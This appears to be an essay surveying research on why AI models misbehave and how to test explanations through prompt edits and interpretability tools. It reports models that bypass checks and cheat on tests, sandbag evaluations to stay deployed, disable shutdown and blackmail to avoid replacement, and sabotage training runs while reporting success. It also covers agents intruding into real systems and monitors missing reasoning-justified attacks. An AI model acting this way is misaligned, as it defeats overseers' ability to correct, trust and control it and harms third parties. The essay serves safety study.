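A case from *Model Incrimination* shows how to test a general motive. Researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Moonshot AI, to set up an automatic check on a code library and then commit its work (save it to the project's official record). The check looks for type errors, places where the code uses the wrong kind of data. The library already had many type errors, so the check blocked the commit. The model could fix them all or break its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13 per cent of runs.

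Its chain of thought often contained remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work". This suggests that the model was avoiding effort, but it might also have misunderstood what the user wanted. The two explanations fit any single run equally well. They differ in what they lead us to expect elsewhere:

| Test | If it avoids effort | If it misunderstood the task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
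| reduce the number of errors | evasion gradually becomes rarer | no particular reason for a change | it gradually became rarer |
| ask in the third person what to do about the errors | it recommends fixing them | it sometimes recommends leaving them | it never recommended leaving them |

"It made a mistake on this occasion" is compatible with almost any result in the first row. An explanation based on a motive that operates across situations would be wrong if the behavior didn't vary with the amount of work, so the result supports that explanation more strongly than it supports a one-off mistake.

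Other explanations are still possible. A long list of errors takes more effort to fix, but it also gives the model more chances to get stuck, so limited ability could produce the same pattern. Reducing the number of errors while making each one harder would help separate aversion to effort from limited ability. If the aversion is general, it should also appear in tasks unrelated to type errors.

Another of Singh and colleagues' experiments shows a weakness in the third-person test. The same model had to find a secret number from unreliable hints, and in 77 per cent of runs it cheated by reading the number from a file. When asked directly afterwards, it called this legitimate about 80 per cent of the time, but it never did so when the researchers asked in the third person. So a model can give the right answer about someone else's conduct and a different answer about its own. If the same happened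 with the type errors, the third-person answers would not show how the model judged the workaround while using it.

The researchers then asked whether the model believed it was going against the user's wishes. If so, it might try to avoid being caught, so they let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine. The narrow option would miss the workaround, but the model did not choose it more often after evading the check than after fixing the errors. This is only weak evidence against deliberate concealment, because the model may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide it. *Model Incrimination* reports a real tendency to avoid effort, but only limited confidence that the model didn't think it was defying the user.

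Even if this is right, the motive does not explain why the model evaded the check in one run and fixed the errors in the next, since the motive was presumably present in both. A much more specific factor may determine which it does. In the secret-number task, Singh and colleagues had the model continue from one of two opening paragraphs they had written in its style. It cheated in 65 per cent of runs after one opening and 38 per cent after the other. The model tended to cheat after openings that discussed the rules and the grading rather than the problem.

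### Judging explanations by unseen cases

These investigations test explanations by what they predict about new situations. Biddulph (2025), in *Procedural vs. Causal Understanding*, argues for a related standard. Procedural understanding of a strategy is the ability to carry it out, and causal understanding is knowing why it works. Most people know that ibuprofen relieves pain but not how it works, so their understanding of it is procedural. They also know that a tightrope walker has to keep their centre of gravity above the rope but could not do it themselves, so their understanding of tightrope walking is causal.

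For AI systems, Biddulph would rather have the causal explanation. "It answers in a friendly and helpful way" may describe a chatbot's strategy well, but we would want to know if it did so to make its overseers complacent until it could seize the data centre. Such a claim is hard to check, but we can check whether an explanation lets a person or another AI solve a wide range of unseen problems as the system would. Biddulph proposes requiring explanations to pass this test, because a procedure detailed enough for every situation will usually have to include the causes. The chatbot's full procedure would include "if my overseers give me certain permissions, try to take over the data centre".

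One commenter objected that causal detail can make an explanation worse, because nobody can use a model of every low-level process. Biddulph replied that detail helps only as we demand success in more situations. This seems right, but the argument has a larger gap. The procedure has to include the takeover only if the unseen problems include a case where the overseers have given those permissions. Without such a case, the friendly explanation scores perfectly, as the coin explanation does in the training levels.

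*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced a similar test for predictions of a model's behaviour, called counterfactual simulatability. An explanation should let an observer infer how the model will respond to other inputs, and those inferences should be correct. The paper measures these two requirements separately, as generality and precision, and allows for cases where the observer can't infer anything. An explanation that cites every pixel of the game agent's screen has no generality.

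An observer may be able to guess the answer without help. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the observer predict the new answer first without the explanation and then with it:

uplift = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) likewise uses a design with two phases, for both people and language models as observers.

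### A test on thousands of behaviours

Karvonen and colleagues' August 2026 paper applies this idea on a much larger scale. They sampled 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had a language model look for unexpected behaviour. An investigating agent then edited each prompt about 10 to 15 times and measured how the rate of that behaviour changed. For example, Google's model Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the investigator renamed the parameters to *a* and *b*, the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

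From each investigation, the researchers extracted claims that a certain edit would change the behaviour substantially. They counted a claim as true if the rate had moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it had moved by at most 15. A predictor, itself a language model, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that read the target model's internal activations:

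- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words
- a sparse autoencoder, which lists the active features with their labels

AUROC, the score used below, is the chance that a predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the predictor could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
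|---|---|---|---|
| the conversation alone | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| also an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| also a natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| also a sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini considerably worse. Their outputs usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the causal link for 3 of 479 true claims.

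Such tools have done better on models with implanted behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), for example, contains 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden tendencies, such as secret loyalty to a country, that its answers do not reveal when it is asked about them. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an implanted tendency is easy to spot because it shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation. By contrast, the cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt.

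The comparison shows that reading activations added nothing to reading the conversation, for behaviours that an edit to the prompt can explain. It doesn't show that circuits are useless for explaining behaviour, because it excludes methods that intervene on the network, such as patching. Intervening would come close to running the experiment the predictor is supposed to predict. Investigators most want these tools when no such edit is available, such as when they want to know whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues regard their result as a bad sign for those cases, and I think that is fair.

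The researchers also trained models to predict how edits would change the models' own behaviour. These models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on claims from new investigations. But when they trained a small model and a different model on the same records of the small model's behaviour, the small model had no detectable advantage in predicting how edits would change that behaviour.

### Generating and discriminating hypotheses

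Karvonen and colleagues doubt that investigators lack hypotheses, although defenders of interpretability tools often say the tools are for suggesting hypotheses that other methods can then check. They took four published cases in which researchers had used a natural-language autoencoder to find the cause of a behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked them to guess the cause. In one case, a model kept stating a wrong answer although its own reasoning had reached the right one, because it had memorised a wrong answer in training. In every case, the first three guesses included the published cause in at least 60 per cent of attempts. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model would rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to get the cause roughly right.

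If so, the hard part is telling the hypotheses apart, and editing the prompt does this well. But there were only four cases, and whoever described the behaviours already knew the causes. The word "roughly" also matters, because a list of guesses is more likely to include the truth if the guesses are broad. Anyone would guess "It was acting ethically" for the funding email, but they might not guess the finding about who receives the warning. An investigator who starts from broad guesses may still have to find the specific conditions by experiment.

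### Specific and general explanations compared

Karvonen and colleagues did not set specific explanations against general ones directly, but several of their results bear on the choice. The fullest is the investigation of randomNum, which tried other names for the parameters:

| Names of the two parameters | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| max, min | 87% |
| upper, lower | 57% |
| range, offset | 20% |
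| a, min | 17% |
| multiplier, offset | 10% |
| max, offset | 7% |
| a, b | 3% |

The most specific explanation, that the words "max" and "min" cause the error, gives us no reason to expect a 57 per cent error rate with "upper" and "lower". The explanation that Gemma is bad at working out ranges is too general, because Gemma is usually right when the names are neutral. The best fit is that pairs of names suggesting upper and lower limits mislead Gemma. We would choose this explanation under proportionality, but the investigator arrived at it after seeing these results, so they are not an independent test of it.

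In other cases the more specific explanation was right. When Gemma had to look up streaming goals on Twitch, it entered "xqc", although the user had named no channel. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting eliminated the behaviour. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions had instead suggested that Gemma was thinking of famous streamers, of whom xQc is one, and the predictor had wrongly concluded that the name's appearance elsewhere in the prompt didn't matter.

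In an example with decompiled code, the predictor made the opposite mistake and gave an explanation that was too specific. Gemma had wrongly interpreted an expression in the code as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising. Without tools, the predictor attributed this error to the surrounding code. But Gemma made the same error when given the expression alone, apparently because it had memorised the association. The tool's descriptions pointed the predictor to this more general and correct explanation.

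A wrong explanation does more damage when it is specific. When the researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour in full, the models named particular edits that they said would change it, and were often wrong. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, which had predicted better from the conversation alone. The untrained models' explanations neither helped nor harmed.

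The choice of test cases also favours behaviours with definite causes. For the main comparison, Karvonen and colleagues removed claims whose mechanism was vague, such as the claim that a character's name depends on some combination of story elements. Predictors did slightly worse when the researchers put these claims back. The trained models had their largest advantage over Claude Opus 4.8 on these claims, with 0.848 against 0.822 for the smaller model. The trained models could evidently learn regularities for which nobody had a clear explanation, specific or general.

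### When one edit changes several things

All of this depends on an edit changing only what the investigator means to change. Hitchcock and Woodward require the same of an intervention, but this is much harder with a prompt than with a coin in a level editor, because each word can affect how a model interprets the rest of the situation.

An edit can fail to remove all of the factor it targets. When Singh and colleagues removed the ethical content from the funding email, ethical reasons still appeared in 26 per cent of the model's justifications, down from 84 per cent, so the true effect of ethical concern may be larger than 30 points. An edit can also change something other than its target. In a variant of the case, the company's drones helped a government to move people off their land. Adding a list of specific laws that permitted this lowered disclosure from 62 to 46 per cent, while a bare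 statement that everything was lawful lowered it to 33 per cent. If both edits changed only the model's belief about legality, we would not expect the less detailed one to have the larger effect. The researchers could not explain the difference.

When Karvonen and colleagues checked claims for such problems, about a tenth involved edits that changed more than one factor. About a tenth also failed when a second agent redid the edit from a description of its purpose, so the original result may have depended on the exact wording. These were short edits to ordinary prompts, and edits to an agent's whole environment leave more room for error. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that, in studies of deception and similar failings, weak experimental design and too few causal interventions have led researchers to read too much into models' behaviour.

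Researchers usually deal with these side effects by testing them in further experiments. In another of Singh and colleagues' cases, the model DeepSeek R1 took a mathematics test and found a note in which a "previous instance" of itself wrote that it had made the questions too easy, to keep developers from accurately assessing models for use in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 answered no in 47 per cent of runs. This fell to 7 per cent when the note came from a whistleblowing employee instead. The researchers concluded that R1 wanted to be consistent with its earlier self.

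But changing the author may also change how far R1 trusts the note. They counted how often R1 expressed doubt about it and found similar rates, 12 per cent for the previous instance and 17 per cent for the employee, so a difference in trust seems unlikely to explain the drop. They also found that removing the note's closing appeal, "I hope you understand why I did this," considerably lowered the rate of deception. R1's consistency with its earlier self therefore depended partly on being asked for understanding, which they could not have learned by comparing the two authors alone.

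## Disputes over whether an agent was confused or had a standing motive

Suppose a company catches its coding agent adding a bug to the code that monitors the agent. Singh and colleagues use this example because it looks like proof of scheming but could be an ordinary mistake, and each calls for a different fix. If something specific to one prompt misled the agent, the company can reword the prompt or have a person approve such changes. If the agent wanted to escape monitoring, it would probably try another way, and the company would have to retrain it or restrict what it can do.

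Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* for agents that cause harm in simulated workplaces. A model that overlooks a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises it and goes ahead. To judge which happened, the researchers consider what the model seemed to believe, what else it could have done, what it wrote in its reasoning, and how its behaviour changed in similar runs.

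An agent can know what it is doing without having a standing motive. In one simulation, Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly made a training run ineffective and then reported that the run had succeeded. It had reasoned that its colleagues would notice if it cancelled the run openly, so confusion is not a plausible explanation. But the scenario included a history in which Gemini had objected to the experiment and its colleagues had overruled it, so the transcript doesn't show whether Gemini would do the same without that history.

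Gemini interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the other eleven models never did so in 200 runs of the same scenario, so the history alone can't explain the sabotage. Lynch and colleagues found similar behaviour from Gemini in other settings, which is some evidence of a broader tendency.

### Models that underperform on purpose

The most detailed public dispute of this kind concerns sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Singh and colleagues gave models an arithmetic test and a documentation file. According to the file, a model that scored above 50 per cent would not be deployed, and its developers would use further training to remove its knowledge of arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 sandbagged in 60.5 per cent of runs and OpenAI's o3 in 31.6 per cent. When the penalty instead applied to scores below 50 per cent, low scores almost disappeared, so the arithmetic was not too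 hard for the models.

The obvious explanation is that the models wanted to be deployed or to keep their abilities, but R1 might have taken the file as a hint to do badly. In its chain of thought, R1 often tried to work out whether the user wanted a high score or a low one. According to the prompt, the developers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, and according to the file, a good score would prevent this.

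Singh and colleagues made two sets of edits to test whether ambiguous instructions explained the sandbagging. In one, they deleted the sentence about deployment, marked the warning as a comment for developers, and made the file longer so that the warning stood out less. In the other, they moved the warning into a record of past changes, with a note that the policy still applied but that models were not supposed to see it. The penalty for a good score remained in force, so a model that cared about deployment still had a reason to sandbag. With these clarifications, sandbagging fell to 4.2 per cent in R1 and to zero in o3. They concluded that ambiguous instructions fully explained both models' behaviour.

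A researcher who co-wrote *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, an earlier paper by Apollo Research and OpenAI, disputed the conclusion about o3. The researcher argued that some combination of edits can make almost any misbehaviour disappear, even in a model deliberately trained to sandbag. Investigators who treat each disappearance as evidence of confusion will miss real cases of deliberate misbehaviour.

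The earlier paper had varied both the wording of the prompt and the consequence of a high score. During the dispute, the co-author added data with 200 samples per condition. In these data, o3 showed no statistically significant sandbagging when the consequence was unrelated to its deployment or abilities, and the gap in accuracy was exactly zero in all but one of these cases. When the consequence concerned deployment or the removal of knowledge, o3 sandbagged under many different wordings.

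One of the forensics authors replied that confusion could also explain this pattern. A prompt that mentions deployment conflicts with the file only if the file threatens to withhold deployment, so other consequences would not confuse o3. The author asked for results from prompts that did not mention deployment. The co-author supplied them, and o3 still sandbagged under many of these prompts, but only for the consequences that affected it. The forensics author accepted that this answered the objection.

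The confusion account could still be right if o3 takes a threat to its deployment as a hint about what the user wants, but ignores other threats. However, an o3 that is confused only when its own deployment or abilities are threatened is hard to distinguish from one that cares about them.

The forensics paper also defends its edits. The researchers designed them for R1, to remove confusion without telling it to do its best, and then applied them to o3 without adjustment. They did not try dozens of changes until one worked, which is a good answer to the charge that they searched for a convenient result. But this doesn't show that confusion was the only cause, because removing one of several causes can be enough to stop a behaviour.

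Suppose a model sandbags when its reasons for a low score outweigh its reasons for a high one. Suppose also that its wish to be deployed has a weight of 2, its impression that the user wants a low score has a weight of 2, and its ordinary tendency to answer correctly has a weight of 3.

| Situation | For a low score | For a high score | Does it sandbag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| original test | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 | yes |
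| the user's wishes are clear | 2 | 3 | no |
| the consequence does not affect the model | 2 | 3 | no |
| the user's wishes are clear, but the prompt puts less weight on doing well (1 instead of 3) | 2 | 1 | yes |

Either clearing up the confusion or removing the motive eliminates the behaviour. Two teams that each tried a different one of these edits could both report a drop to zero and reach opposite conclusions. Only the last row shows that the motive can be enough to produce the behaviour without the confusion.

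The two sides ended up closer than they had first seemed. The forensics researchers called their concluding sentence about o3 an oversight. They said confusion was consistent with o3's behaviour in their test but far from established, partly because they could not read o3's full chain of thought. They also said they had not investigated o3 rigorously and should have discussed the earlier results. The co-author agreed that confusion could explain the behaviour in that test, and claimed only that some part of o3's sandbagging, however small, came from seeking deployment. The two studies also used different documentation files, which might account for some of the disagreement.

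The forensics researchers remained confident about R1, and the co-author did not claim to know that model well. A conclusion about one model may not apply to another. For example, *Model Incrimination* reports that reward hacking (getting a high score in ways the developers did not intend) is strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones.

Even R1's case is less clear than the drop to 4.2 per cent suggests. When the researchers told R1 only that they wanted an accurate picture of its maximum ability, it still sandbagged in 34.9 per cent of runs. In one of these, R1 acknowledged the statement, then decided to get half the answers wrong, reasoning that it had to avoid doing too well if it was to be deployed. Singh and colleagues take this to mean that R1 gave the file priority over the clarification. But we would expect the same reasoning from a model that wanted to be deployed.

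If a developer only wants an accurate score on this test, rewriting the documentation is enough under either explanation. The difference matters outside the test, because a model that wants to be deployed but follows clear instructions may still act on that wish when instructions are unclear, and developers can't make every prompt clear.

### Causes and triggers

Similar doubts apply to two other well-known cases. In one, models solving math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated whether the models were trying to preserve themselves. They found that the models were unsure whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers specified that the shutdown instruction came first, the models stopped resisting.

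This rules out a self-preservation drive strong enough to override a clear order, but not a weaker one that influences what a model does when its orders conflict. To look for a weaker drive, we could keep the conflicting orders and change what shutdown means for the model. If shutdown only paused the work and another copy of the model would finish it, both a model that was merely trying to complete its task and one that wanted to survive would have less reason to interfere. A better comparison would let the task finish in every case and vary only whether the model itself kept running.

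The other case comes from simulations published in 2025, in which models threatened to expose a person's secrets to avoid being shut down or replaced. Hopman and colleagues noticed that the prompt told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When they removed this instruction, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86 to 18 per cent.

At least 79 per cent (68/86) of the blackmail would not have happened without the instruction, by the same calculation we used for the funding email. The instruction was therefore a cause, but we might call it a trigger, like a spark that sets off an explosion in a room full of gas. Whether we cite the spark or the gas depends on which contrast we want to explain, as it did with the rabbit and the foxes.

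The instruction explains why Opus 4.1's blackmail rate was 68 points higher with this prompt than with the edited one, but not why Opus 4.1 responded with blackmail rather than arguing its case or accepting the shutdown. To find out how much this depends on the model, we would give other models the same prompt, or change Opus 4.1's training and keep the prompt the same. The 18 per cent blackmail rate that remained with the edited prompt also needs an explanation that doesn't cite the instruction.

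Whatever part the models played in the blackmail, they may not have been acting on a wish to survive. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had a negligible effect on how often they went on to blackmail. This is evidence against self-preservation, the most obvious motive, though a model's reasoning may leave out what drives its behavior.

We can also ask how often strategic considerations matter across many situations, instead of arguing about one prompt at a time. The British government's AI Security Institute did this in *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, running 23 models more than 600,000 times in 11 simulated environments where 12 factors could be switched on and off independently. The researchers classed six factors as strategic because they should matter to an agent with goals of its own. These included whether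 the agent's goals conflicted with its operators' and whether anyone was monitoring it. The other six included the scenario's date and explicit instructions not to do anything people would disapprove of.

On average, strategic factors accounted for about half of the changes in how often models did things they were not supposed to do. The share ranged from roughly 30 to 70 per cent across individual models. A conflict of goals multiplied the rate of such behaviour by about 1.5, and there is some evidence that the effect was larger in more capable models.

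The even split depends on which factors the researchers chose, as UK AISI acknowledges, and it doesn't mean that half of all incidents come from confusion. It also doesn't show why a strategic factor has its effect. A conflict of goals might give the model a reason to delete a message, or it might only make the option of deleting it more noticeable. Still, most of the models responded substantially to both kinds of factor, which makes it hard to maintain that such behaviour is always confusion or always the pursuit of a goal.

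### Explaining the incidents of 2026

In 2026, these questions became relevant to attacks on real systems. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access and asked to find a piece of secret information. A configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

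At first, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Its models had repeatedly written that the systems they were attacking were simulated, and the company assumed they believed this. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that explanation and said it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements. It now attributes the incidents to tendencies toward biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a readiness to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

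The evidence is strongest for Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. The investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated the evidence as real only 1 per cent of the time. It could therefore recognise the signs, but something about the situation kept it from doing so.

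The investigators then edited the transcript at one decision point, adding signs that the systems were real, and let the model continue from there. Mythos 5 said that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of continuations, up from about 11 per cent, but it went on with the harmful plan about as often as before. If it had been acting on a belief that it was in a simulation, we would expect doubt about that belief to have made it more cautious. The test is imperfect, because a model can admit that something might be real while still thinking it unlikely. When the investigators added an outright statement that the systems were real, Mythos 5 stopped pursuing the original plan, although in 22 per cent of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

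A reminder to attack only the named targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it came immediately before the decision, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. This suggests that the model also tended to continue whatever it was already doing, which is neither a false belief about the environment nor a hidden goal.

The same general description, that the model disregarded possible harm in order to finish its task, covers other incidents in which the models gave different accounts of their situation and responded to different edits:

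| Model | What it wrote about its targets | What made it stop or hold back in replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | they were simulated | an unambiguous statement that they were real |
| an unnamed research model | they belonged to a simulated copy of the internet | permission to give up, offered when its original target stopped working |
| Opus 4.7 | they were real but part of the exercise | a notice that it was not authorised |

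Someone who knew only that Opus 4.7 was "reckless" could not have predicted which edits would reduce how often it acted against a company's system. The rate was 69 per cent before the model was given more evidence that the company was real, and 67 per cent after. A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23 per cent, and most of those cases involved only reading. A more forceful note from the operator reduced it to zero.

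The research model had stopped by itself after recognising the name of a real company. When the investigators replayed the transcript from that point, it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of cases, so the original stop is weak evidence of good character. When they gave it permission to abandon the task soon after its target had failed, it always did so. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command did not work. In both cases, the lack of a way out explains much of why the model continued, but not why it was willing to turn to other people's systems.

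The best evidence for the claim that these tendencies are lasting comes from new simulations. In a similar security test that had no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs. The newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent. Mythos 5 also tried to get past the limits of its environment in about 60 per cent of runs on ordinary programming and data tasks, so the tendency is not confined to security tests. Anthropic warns that an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour in these simulations, and that models that concluded they were in a simulation were right.

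The investigators found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done. They examined the models' internal activations and consider the results only weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express. Some of the investigators disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, and Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its analysis.

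The company found no single root cause in training. Biased reasoning occurred in training but did not become more common as training went on, so the training tasks do not seem to have rewarded it directly. The company did find that one decision probably made Mythos 5 worse. It had prepared impossible training tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure, but left them out of the final version, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy and partly because employees found the version without them more useful.

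In a later experiment, the investigators took a copy of Mythos 5 from the middle of its training and trained it further on a broader set of such tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The released model scored about 4.1. This is good evidence that more of this training would have reduced the problem. It explains why Mythos 5's reasoning was more biased than it might have been, but not why the bias arose.

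A habit learned in training may also be relevant to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic tested eight production models in a simplified simulation of the incident, and none carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack carried it out in 38 per cent of runs. This shows that such training can produce the attack in one model, and makes reward hacking a reasonable hypothesis about OpenAI's agents. Investigators would need evidence from those agents to confirm it.

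Explaining Anthropic's incidents at different levels leads to different remedies. The configuration error explains how the models reached real systems, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But isolation does not help with an agent that needs internet access to do its job. If the fault is a lasting tendency to disregard harm, the remedy is to remove training tasks that reward cheating and add tasks that reward stopping. The more specific findings suggest smaller changes, such as stating which systems are in scope, repeating this during long tasks, and giving the model a working way to quit.

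The explanation also affects how to design a monitor. One of the company's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts after the event, would have flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that the targets were simulated. When the investigators removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about half. But hiding the reasoning could make the monitor miss other attacks, because it would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model had not written about the harm it was causing.
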